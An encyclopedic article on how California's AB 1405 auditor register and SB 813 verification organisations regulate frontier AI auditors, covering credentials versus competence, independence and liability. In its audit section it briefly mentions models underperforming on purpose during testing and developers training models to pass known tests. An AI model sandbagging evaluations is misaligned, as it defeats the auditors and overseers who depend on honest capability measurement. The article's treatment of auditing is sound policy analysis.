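# Licensing and registration of frontier AI developers and auditors, and the testing of their competence

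## What registration, certification and licensing each establish

Under licensing and registration schemes for artificial intelligence (AI), governments list, approve or give permission to the people and companies that build or check the most capable AI systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, though each law sets its own threshold. An AI auditor is a person or organisation that assesses an AI system, or a developer's practices, on behalf of someone else. Since 2023 lawmakers have proposed or passed schemes for both, borrowing the terms "register", "certify", "license" and "accredit" from the regulation of older occupations such as medicine and accountancy.

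Registration, certification and licensing all produce records. A record of credentials is easy to keep and consult. Competence, meaning the ability to do a specific piece of work to a stated standard, is harder to establish, and a person can have credentials without competence or the reverse.

An auditor in California in 2029 might hold a certificate in AI auditing from a private association and appear on the state register. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit must have joined that register by then. A company that wants its model checked and finds her name there knows that she exists, that the state can reach her, and that she may lawfully do the work. But whether she would notice a dangerous capability in the model depends on what the association required of her before issuing the certificate, which a reader of the register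 may have no way to find out.

### Who may work, and what anyone checks

Three questions help to sort the schemes: whom the law bars from working, what somebody checks before entry, and what somebody checks afterwards.

Registration can be compulsory and still involve almost no checking. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, describes it as a requirement that people notify the state of their name, address and services before starting work. They do not have to prove any training. The Vermont Statutes (2020) similarly define it as formal notice of an intention to practise.

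Certification protects a title. Anyone may do the work, but only people who have met the certifier's requirements may call themselves certified, so someone who loses the certificate can keep practising without the title. Licensing protects both the title and the work, so practising without a licence is unlawful. A regulator holds licensees to its standards for as long as they practise. Accreditation applies to bodies that certify, inspect or audit others. An accreditor examines such a body and formally recognises it as fit for that job.

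| Scheme | Whom the law bars from working | Checks before entry | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Anyone not on the list, where the law makes listing compulsory | That the applicant has supplied the required details | Vary by law; misconduct may lead to removal |
| Certification | Nobody; only holders may use the title | Whatever the certifier chooses: a course, experience, an examination | Usually periodic renewal; revocation costs the title |
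| Licensing | Anyone without a licence | Qualifications that the law or regulator sets | Conduct against the regulator's standards; revocation costs the right to work |
| Accreditation | Nobody, unless a law reserves the work for accredited bodies | Whether an organisation is fit to certify, inspect or audit | Vary by scheme; the accreditor may withdraw recognition |

Actual usage does not always match the table. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies credentials by issuer, with certifications coming from non-governmental bodies and licences from government, but Vermont law provides for certification by a state regulator. The National Governors Association points out that a "certified nurse aide" in the United States generally needs the certificate to work in a nursing facility, which makes it effectively a licence. Its guide also distinguishes "registration" from a "registry", which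 is any list of people, including a list of licensed physicians. An auditor's presence on an official list therefore establishes very little until the reader looks up the rule for getting onto it.

A scheme can also rely almost entirely on the last column. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, cites a distinction that Wolfson and colleagues drew in 1980 between regulating inputs and regulating outputs. An authority that regulates inputs keeps unqualified people out, while one that regulates outputs lets anyone enter, monitors their performance and removes those who fall short. Regulating outputs is attractive where bad work shows up quickly. It looks weaker for AI audits, because an auditor who misses a fault issues the same clean report as one who checked properly and found none, and the fault may take a long time to surface.

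### Legal force and the strength of the test

Legal force rises roughly in order from registration to licensing, but a scheme with more legal force does not necessarily test the holder's skill more rigorously.

Under Vermont's definition, a licence may rest on either graduation from an approved training programme or acceptable performance in an examination. A state could therefore bar everyone else from an occupation without testing the people it licenses, provided they had completed an approved course. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that earning a licence or certification "often includes passing an exam", which implies that some do not require one.

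Ambulance work in the United States shows that a certificate with no legal force of its own can involve more testing than a compulsory register does. The National Registry of EMTs, a private non-profit body, is a certifier in the sense used here, despite its name. According to its *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure*, it certifies emergency medical staff who have completed its education requirements and demonstrated their skills in examinations, while state offices separately grant permission to work. This is the registry's own account of its examinations, and it does not establish how well they identify good medics.

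For the Californian auditor, the legal force comes from the state's entry, but any evidence of skill would have to come from the association's certificate. How much evidence the certificate provides depends on the association.

### Four things a record may show

Registration, the simplest of the three, establishes who a person is, where to find them and what services they offer. A client can then make a complaint, and a regulator can trace someone who has done harm. Registration does not establish whether the person can do the job.

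A record may also show training received. A degree or course certificate is evidence that the holder was taught something, and perhaps that a teacher was satisfied at the time. A job history similarly shows that someone spent time near the work. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document through which developers of the most advanced models can meet duties under the EU's AI Act, relies on this kind of evidence. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers' outside evaluators must have relevant technical expertise, academic or professional. A doctorate or a suitable job would seem to meet that requirement as worded.

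Examined knowledge is stronger evidence, because someone has marked the candidate's answers. A candidate who passes a written exam on AI auditing can probably explain what red-teaming is (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but may not be able to do it well against an unfamiliar model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the effectiveness of red-teaming depends on the skill of the people who do it.

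Finally, a record may show that the candidate did the job well, because someone watched them do it, or a close sample of it, and compared the result with a known answer or an expert's judgement. Only this kind of record demonstrates skill. It is also the most expensive evidence to collect, and it goes out of date, since a person who could find the faults in one generation of models may not be able to find them in the next.

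A register can display all four kinds of information in the same format. A "recorded credential" is any certificate, accreditation, degree or licence that a register lists as held, whatever the holder did to earn it.

### Competence, independence and honesty

A skilled auditor can still produce a misleading report. She may leave out a fault she found because the developer pays her fees, or describe tests she never ran. Testing her technical ability does not prevent either. Rules about money and conduct are meant to, but they will not help an unskilled auditor find faults she would otherwise miss.

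Drafters of AI rules tend to list these qualities separately. The EU code, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", so evaluators must be both qualified and independent. The think tank interface, which wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators, lists competence, independence and organisational integrity as three standards.

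Independence and honesty need different safeguards. For independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that payment should never depend on results, that people moving between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period, and that auditors should disclose their financial ties. They also propose that audit firms avoid relying on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher figure because there are so few frontier developers to work for. For honesty, the useful safeguards are documentation full enough for a second auditor to repeat the work, and a named lead auditor who signs the findings.

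Independence and competence can conflict. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, and many still hold shares. A strict ban on such ties would protect independence but shrink the pool of competent auditors, perhaps badly. Under the compromise Brundage and colleagues propose, lead auditors may hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and other team members must disclose theirs. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude recent employees, they may serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. That seems sensible for a young field, though some of the most skilled people on an audit may be among the least independent.

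### What a frontier AI audit consists of

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adopts a general definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation of something against predefined standards. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities require access to non-public information. Their account is more a proposal than a description of settled practice, and several of them work at organisations that carry out such assessments, which gives them an interest in the field's growth. It is still the most detailed account of the work that an auditor would have to be competent at.

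As part of that work, auditors test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They run private sets of tests, then probe by hand for what the tests missed. They may ask for versions with the safety filters switched off, to learn how much harm a model could do if the filters failed. They also have to consider whether a model is underperforming on purpose, and whether the version they are testing is the one that customers use.

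A second part is security. A developer may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) poorly protected on an internal server. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards. An auditor who examined only the public service would therefore badly misjudge the company, even if the findings about that service were accurate. At the more demanding audit levels, the auditor also accounts for the developer's computing hardware, partly to detect large undisclosed training runs.

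The third part is the company's conduct, measured against its own commitments. For example, under the EU code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs must write a framework that states when it will run extra evaluations, the tiers of risk it recognises, the protections it would need at each tier, and who inside the company is responsible. An auditor can then check whether the evaluations took place when they should have, and whether the protections were ready when a model reached a higher tier. The evidence lies in release checklists, decision records and interviews with staff, so the work is closer to an investigator's than to a programmer's.

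The skill an audit requires depends on how much assurance the client wants. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels. An audit at the lowest level takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditor largely accepts the company's statements at face value. A second-level audit takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditor must reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations, so someone competent at the first level may lack the skill for the second. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

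The paper's sample conclusion for the lowest audit level states that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An unskilled team could honestly write the same conclusion about a dangerous model that a skilled team could write about a safe one. The paper warns that audits at this level cannot detect capabilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out.

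Testing auditors is also difficult because competence can only be judged against a stated standard, and the standards for frontier AI auditing are underdeveloped. Verma and colleagues write that the field lacks the standardised tools and metrics of financial or healthcare auditing, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier systems. Nebraska's state code, which the National Governors Association quotes, treats licensing as most appropriate when unqualified practice could seriously harm the public, practitioners work without close supervision, the occupation's scope is clear enough to distinguish it from others, and the general public does not perform its tasks. Frontier AI auditing arguably meets all of these conditions except clear scope.

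### A person, a team and an organisation

Hardly anyone is an expert in model evaluation, information security, corporate governance and a specialist field such as virology. Brundage and colleagues say an audit needs expertise in at least the first three and AI safety, plus specialists where a risk requires them. They expect most auditing organisations to lack some of this expertise for some time and to use subcontractors, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

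Individuals, teams and organisations can each be competent, but evidence about one level is a poor guide to the others. A team's competence depends on what its members can do, whether their skills cover the work, and how they pass findings to each other. If the model testers assume that the security specialists have checked where the weights are stored, but the specialists have looked only at the office network, the team will miss an exposed server even if every member is excellent. An organisation's competence lies in the methods, internal review of draft findings and staffing practices that persist when individuals leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting organisations based on their credentialed staff and quality management, which are reasonable evidence about the firm but rather indirect evidence about any particular audit.

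The records can easily cover different parties. Suppose the Californian auditor's firm is on the register, and she holds the certificate and leads the audit, but a subcontractor spends three weeks trying to make the model misbehave. The subcontractor is a graduate student with the right technical skills. Brundage and colleagues would allow people without accreditation to do such technical analysis within a limited role, partly so that they can learn the trade. The client could find the firm's registration and the lead auditor's certificate in order and still have no evidence about the student, on whose work the central finding depends.

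## California's register of AI auditors

The Californian auditor would appear on a register created by Assembly Bill 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Auditors do not have to pass a test to join the register. The Act addresses competence mostly through duties that apply after registration.

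The register covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. No company has to commission one. In August 2026, legislative staff noted in an analysis reproduced by CalMatters that California had not yet required independent AI audits, although several bills had proposed doing so.

The definition still seems to cover some voluntary work on frontier models. California's existing Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer hired an outside firm to check whether its internal processes followed the framework, that check would probably be a covered audit. Only testing the model for dangerous capabilities might not count, because the definition refers to the company's controls and processes. If that reading is right, unregistered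 people could still do some of the work that requires the most skill.

### What an applicant files

An auditor that registers must give the Government Operations Agency, the state body that will run the register, six things:

- its business name
- its business contact details
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts covered audits
- "any relevant certifications or accreditations" it holds
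- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to any standards the auditor applies and describes the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods

The auditor must also pay an annual fee and send updated information within 90 days of any change that makes its entry materially inaccurate or incomplete. The agency issues a registration number and publishes the information the auditor supplied. Because the law counts partnerships and corporations as auditors, a firm can register under its business name without naming the people who will do the work.

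The Act does not require an examination or a minimum credential, and the agency has no duty to verify the filing, for example by asking an issuer whether a certificate is genuine. An applicant with no certificates can leave that item blank, and one who lists a certificate does not have to say what she did to earn it. The Act also gives no grounds for rejecting an applicant who has supplied everything on the list. A false entry would presumably be a violation for which the agency could later remove the auditor, if someone noticed it.

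According to CalMatters, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff similarly wrote in April 2025 that an earlier version of the scheme did "not include an evaluation or endorsement" of the auditors who joined. They compared it to a list of people who had agreed to follow good practice.

Of the six items, only the standard operating procedure could do much to help an expert judge an auditor's skill. An expert might learn from it, for example, that the auditor never tests a model with the safety filters switched off. But the Act requires only references to standards and an explanation of whatever claims the auditor chooses to make, so an applicant who makes no claims about accuracy doesn't have to explain it. Applicants may also make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets. This helps prevent developers from reading an auditor's private tests and preparing their models for them,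 but the published procedure may then leave out the details an expert would want to see.

### From enrolment to registration

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025 as a scheme for the "enrollment" of auditors. The Assembly passed it by 62 votes to 4 that June, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back in August, and it stalled for almost a year. Senators amended it heavily on 25 August 2026. Both houses approved the new version five days later, the Senate by 29 to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 6.

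| | Enrolment (July 2025 version) | Registration (enacted 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Work closed to outsiders | Conducting an audit that a state statute requires | Offering, selling or conducting an audit of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Credentials filed | Certifications and accreditations, with the names of the bodies that issued them | Certifications and accreditations |
| Operating procedure | Detailed enough for a third party to assess it against recognised standards | References to the standards applied; redactions allowed |
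| Claims about methods | Documents that substantiate them | A description of their basis |
| Competence of staff | No specific duty | The team must have the necessary skills; the agency may adopt further standards |
| Removal from the list | No express power | Possible after a violation, with notice and a chance to put it right |

The final Act has much more legal force than the 2025 bill. The bill's ban on unlisted auditors would have affected nobody at first, because no state law then required the audits it covered, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted. The enacted ban also covers voluntary audits, and the advertising of audits. But the 2026 amendments made the filing less informative.

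The original bill would have required auditors to name the source of their credentials "to ensure that they are legitimate", according to *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The August 2026 amendments removed that requirement. A client can still ask an auditor who issued her certificate, but the Act does not guarantee that the register will show it.

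The bill as introduced had auditors state the types of AI system they were "qualified" to audit. In April 2025 the committee changed this to the types they were "enrolling" to audit, which was more accurate because nobody was going to check their qualifications. In 2026 the item was removed, and auditors now list laws instead. A firm that has audited only hiring software and one that specialises in frontier models need not describe this difference except in their own 500 words.

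The Act requires the register to open by 1 January 2029, the day its ban on unregistered audits begins. Newsom brought the opening forward in Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026. The Mondaq article's list of deadlines gives the new date as 1 December 2027. Elsewhere the article gives 1 May 2027, but this appears to be a mistake, because that is the deadline for publishing the rules on a separate, voluntary tier of auditors under the companion law, SB 813. The order did not move the start of the ban, so auditors will be able to register for about thirteen months before registration becomes mandatory.

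### Where the Act addresses competence

The 2026 amendments introduced the first explicit duty of competence. A registered auditor must ensure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to perform it competently, including any specialised expertise the subject needs. Because the requirement is collective, a firm can meet it with the mix of specialists that a frontier audit needs. The duty would also cover the graduate student in the earlier example if the firm had assigned him to the audit.

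The auditor, however, decides whether its own team is competent. A careful firm will turn down work it cannot do, but a firm that has never looked for a model's hidden capabilities may not know how hard they are to find, and could honestly conclude that its staff are qualified. The duty gives the state something to enforce after a bad audit, which the 2025 version did not, but it gives clients no evidence of the auditor's competence beforehand.

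Registered auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards appropriate to the system, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards may well exist for a routine check of a company's record-keeping. They are thin for frontier models, as Brundage and colleagues conceded, so the qualification could remove most of the duty where it would be most useful. AB 1405 gives nobody the task of writing standards for AI audits. An earlier version of SB 813 would have given that task to a new state commission, according to a separate analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

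Finally, auditors must comply with any additional professional standards on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence or conduct that the agency adopts. The agency may adopt none, but this is the provision through which it could change the character of the register.

### Whether the agency could require an examination

A separate section of the Act lets the agency make regulations "reasonably necessary" to carry out the law's purposes. Suppose the agency used that power and its power over competence standards to require every lead auditor to pass a practical test on a model with known faults. An auditor who objected could challenge the rule in court.

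The agency would have a decent argument, because a rule requiring lead auditors to show they can find a known fault is a standard of competence in the ordinary sense. Bauer-Kahan also described the bill as setting "minimum transparency, competency, and ethical standards" for auditors, which suggests that competence was one of its purposes from the start.

One objection to reading an examination requirement into AB 1405 is that the power to set standards applies to auditors who have already registered. A different part of the Act sets the conditions for registering, and these only require auditors to supply information. SB 813, which Newsom signed the same day, requires auditors to demonstrate expertise before the state designates them, which suggests that the legislature would have written a similar requirement into AB 1405 if it had wanted one. An examination would also be hard to reconcile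 with AB 1405's two statements that the state does not endorse the auditors it registers.

The agency would probably be safer making a test a condition of conducting audits than a condition of registering. The effect would be similar, because an auditor who worked without passing would be in violation and the agency could start to remove her from the register. But the register would still list people who had not passed, unless the agency also published the results. A court could interpret either power more broadly or more narrowly than this.

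Money may be a bigger obstacle to testing auditors than the law. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. This covers a website, staff, complaints and management of the fund, but no testing. The estimate predates the power over competence standards, so it reflects the original plan for an administrative office without examiners and not necessarily what the agency intends now. The agency may charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If only a few dozen firms register, the cost of writing and marking a serious practical test could make those fees very high.

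### Licensed accountants

Accountants must register like other auditors. However, if they hold a current licence from the California Board of Accountancy, or work for a firm with its permit, the Act deems them to satisfy all its independence and competence duties when they carry out assurance work under it. In return, they must comply with their profession's own standards, including the state's accountancy law and the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

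That same list includes the competence standards that the agency may adopt. So even if the agency created an examination through those standards, a licensed accountant could apparently skip it.

Accountants who rely on the exemption in AB 1405 must still meet the AICPA code's requirement of professional competence and due care. An accountant who took on work she could not do would breach the code and lose the exemption. However, the accountancy profession decides what counts as competent. Her licence qualifies her to practise accountancy, and AB 1405 does not require her to have passed an examination, taken a course or done any previous work in AI.

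The arrangement has some merit, because accountants are used to checking a company's internal controls and have established rules about evidence and independence that AI auditors mostly lack. An accountant could probably establish whether a developer ran its safety evaluations on the promised date, who approved the results and whether anyone overruled them, and might do so better than a machine-learning researcher. But judging whether those evaluations could have detected a dangerous capability takes a different skill, and an accountant's licence is no evidence of that skill.

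The August 2026 amendments added the exemption for accountants, after the Board of Accountancy had criticised the bill. In its comments on the 2025 version, which CalMatters reproduces, the board predicted "inconsistencies in who can perform the audits" and overlapping regulation of auditors. The exemption reduces the overlap but creates a new inconsistency, because two firms could now carry out the same audit under competence rules written by different bodies.

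### Complaints, investigation and removal

The agency must prominently display, beside the entries, a statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. A client who reads it should not mistake the list for a guarantee. But auditors must also show their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and the Act does not require the disclaimer there. Someone who first sees the number in a brochure may well take it as a sign of official approval.

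Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency keeps each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and shares it with other state bodies when enforcement requires it. The Act does not require the agency to publish the reports, so a client looking up an auditor might see her certificates but not the complaints against her.

The agency may, but need not, investigate after receiving a report. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority, though it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The Act sets no fines of its own. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the rules, it notifies the Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures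 and reports back.

These checks apply to finished audits and depend on someone noticing that an audit was poor. The audit report goes to the company that paid for it, which has little reason to complain about a clean result. The Act does not require the auditor or the company to send the report to the agency or publish it, and it does not provide for routine inspection of finished audits. An auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct the audit, but only after a complaint had started an investigation.

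As a safeguard, the audit report must describe the limits of the audit, including matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. A knowledgeable reader could learn a good deal from an honest account of those limits, but it would not reveal a fault that the auditor looked for and failed to recognise.

Junior staff on the audit team are probably best placed to report incompetence, since they know whether anyone ran the tests or understood the results. The Act forbids registered auditors to stop employees from reporting suspected violations or to retaliate against those who do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, TechNet and other industry groups objected that whistleblower laws already protected these workers. Even if they are right, there is a strong reason to encourage insiders to complain, because the scheme's investigations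 start with complaints.

### The arguments over the bill

Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, argued for the register on the grounds that companies facing new duties to assess their AI would need somewhere to find auditors, and the state could list the available firms in one place. The Act should achieve that, but companies will have to find out for themselves which firms are good.

Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, said that the bill would "designate AI auditors" and so help create an "ecosystem of qualified organizations". This overstates what the bill does. The agency registers those who apply, and nothing in that process makes them qualified. Steady demand for registered auditors might lead firms to hire better people over time, but it could equally attract firms that register because it is easy. Anthropic would also be a likely customer for such audits,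 so its support is not disinterested.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, another supporter, called the requirements "very basic" and a starting point for later safeguards. This seems a stronger defence, because the state cannot test or inspect auditors it cannot identify, and the ten-year archive would give a future regulator audits to examine. The Omidyar Network's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from a philanthropic investor, backed the bill and SB 813 as complementary measures. But SB 813's higher tier is voluntary, so an auditor can register without joining it and sell covered audits indefinitely.

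The Senate Judiciary Committee said AB 1405 carried out several recommendations from a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency. The NTIA had suggested that auditors might need to be certified to ensure they had the appropriate expertise. It also wanted auditors to show their work so that others could evaluate them, especially before there were agreed standards. AB 1405 created no certification process, and later amendments weakened its requirement that auditors disclose their methods.

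The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. It raised these points as concerns in April 2025 and opposed the bill outright by that summer, as its letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), shows.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that many AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools. It added that professional bodies offered certificate courses, that auditors could borrow methods from other safety-critical fields, and that practice would improve as audits became more common. It also pointed out that developers' testing of their own systems is unregulated too. This last point is a fair reason to involve outsiders, but the existence of firms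 and courses does not answer the worry about quality. The committee itself notes in a footnote that each organisation markets and runs its own courses.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA objected that the bill made audits compulsory before there were qualified people to do them, but the bill required registration and left audits optional. Their complaint about a "lack of meaningful professional requirements" had some merit when applied to the 2025 text. The 2026 amendments partly addressed it with the duty to assemble a competent team and the power to set further standards, but did not make it harder to join the register.

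In 2026 the Business Software Alliance added that a general framework for auditors risked leading legislators to choose audits before they had identified the problem. The Act does not commit California to compulsory audits, but it may make them easier to adopt. A legislator proposing to require audits in 2029 will be able to say that the state already has registered auditors, and other legislators may not ask how those auditors came to be registered.

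### Two applications

Two hypothetical firms apply when the register opens. The first has four people who have spent years attacking frontier models to find their weaknesses, but none of them holds a certificate in AI auditing. In their operating procedure, they refer to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal body, and claim that their methods are reliable because they have tried them on models in which they had planted faults. They redact the details because a developer who read them could train a model to pass.

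The second firm advises companies on regulatory compliance. None of its staff has ever tested a frontier model, but the firm lists a certificate that one of them earned in a short online course. Its procedure cites the same federal guidance. The firm claims that its methods are reliable because of "internal validation", in which two colleagues read the checklist and agreed with it, and it redacts the details as a trade secret.

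Both firms pay the fee and receive a number. Each entry shows contact details, a list of laws, a confident description and a procedure with the middle redacted. The main visible difference is the certificate, which makes the second firm look better. If a frontier developer hires that firm to audit its safety controls, the firm will probably breach its duty to supply a competent team on the first day of work. Its staff may not know enough to recognise the breach, and nothing in the register would warn the developer.

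## California's designated verification organisations and the proposal to license them

Both hypothetical firms could also apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs), a higher status created by Senate Bill 813 (Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency designates "as having demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The Act does not define what counts as a demonstration, so the agency has to decide, and it could accept a list of degrees or require a supervised test.

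Designation is a form of certification, and no developer has to hire an IVO. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, told United Nations officials in September 2026 that AI companies would be evaluated "by folks that understand the process, that understand the technology", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). Whether the evaluators have that understanding will depend largely on the criteria that the agency writes.

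### What the agency must write

The agency has to produce application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or terminating it.

An applicant must submit its qualifications "demonstrating competence", information that addresses each of the agency's criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application. This is a considerable advance on the register, where the agency simply publishes what auditors send in.

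When writing the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, engages staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from a developer at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Licensed accountants are not exempt here, although AB 1405 exempts them from its competence rules.

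SB 813's wording gives some support both to relying on credentials and to requiring a test. The phrase about qualifications "demonstrating competence" implies that a qualification can itself be a demonstration, so a doctorate and a good CV might be enough. But the criteria concern an applicant's assessment of "an AI system or model in operation", and the most natural way to judge that is to watch the applicant assess one. The agency would have a stronger case for requiring a test under SB 813 than under AB 1405, because SB 813 lets it decide which applicants to admit.

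A separate clause requires the agency, as far as practicable, to accept reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" elsewhere, provided they also satisfy SB 813. This spares a competent firm from proving the same thing twice, but it could weaken the evidence behind a designation. If the agency designated a firm because another body had approved it, the designation's reliability would depend on that body's checks.

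The agency must convene working groups on the standards and criteria, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but they work for the companies that IVOs will examine. Although those companies compete with each other, they may all prefer quick, undemanding audits.

For suspension and termination, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The Act does not set an expiry date for a designation or require the agency to re-examine an IVO's skill. But the agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as the technology changes, so it could add periodic re-examination itself.

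### Annual reports and the effect of an audit in court

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, describes changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and updates its application. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

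These reports could show that an IVO had changed its methods or taken money from a new source. The Act does not require the IVO to disclose how many faults it found, or which faults were discovered after it had issued a clean report. This information would be a crude measure of competence, since an IVO that took on the most dangerous models would probably have the worst record, but there is little other evidence of an IVO's competence after designation.

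Under the Act, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place in accordance with a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can reply that the auditor was incompetent. The injured person might also use the audit against the developer, for instance if the developer ignored a fault found in the audit.

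The clause concerns the standard the auditor followed and does not mention who the auditor was. Read literally, it would cover an audit by any firm that used an identified standard, even if the firm was never an IVO. Designation might still make the audit more persuasive to a jury. The statement the agency must publish with its criteria says only that the state does not endorse any AI system or model, whereas the register's disclaimer covers the auditors themselves.

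### From immunity to evidence

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. The March 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, illustrates the bill's effect on liability with a hypothetical self-driving car. A developer sells a certified AI application to a company that runs a fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have held either company liable. The staff noted that the bill's only penalty was that the certifier could lose its designation.

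A single mistake by the Attorney General could have denied compensation to everyone injured by a wrongly certified product. The vetting of applicants was weak given that risk. The Attorney General would have considered the qualifications of an applicant's staff and the rigour of its proposed methods, but would have had to designate at least one organisation and could not have modified an applicant's plan. Several groups doubted that the office had the technical expertise to judge the plans. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, would qualify.

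In April 2025, McNerney agreed to amendments under which certification would instead create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A court would assume due care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The presumption protected only developers, so the family in the example could have sued the fleet operator as usual. To win against the developer, they would still have had to overcome the presumption, and much of the evidence they needed would have been in the developer's files.

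By January 2026 the bill assigned designation to a new standards commission, and the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption. TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", a reasonable description of a voluntary certificate with no legal benefit. In the summer, legislators moved the proposed commission to another agency and told it to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance and another for developers that substantially exceeded it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) sets out amendments that include the clause making an audit relevant but not conclusive.

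| Version | Who designates | Effect in a lawsuit | Cost of a wrong designation to an injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Loses any claim based on negligence |
| April 2025 amendments | Attorney General | Court presumes that the developer took due care | Has to find evidence to overcome the presumption |
| January 2026 | Standards commission | None listed | Keeps the claim, but may have trusted a badly checked product |
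| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | A court may give a poor audit too much weight |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, using its own criteria | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | A court may give a poor audit too much weight |

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to evaluate standards for medicine, finance, transport and the many other fields that use AI. The final amendments abolished the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, with the working groups to advise it. However, the Act doesn't require the agency to employ anyone who has tested a frontier model.

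The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued in 2025 that no special defence was needed, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good industry standards, and a jury could give a certifier's standards whatever weight they deserved. The enacted clause comes close to that position. Because an injured person can still challenge the auditor in court, a wrong designation would now do less harm, and a weak check on entry is easier to accept.

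### Private regulators and the race to be lenient

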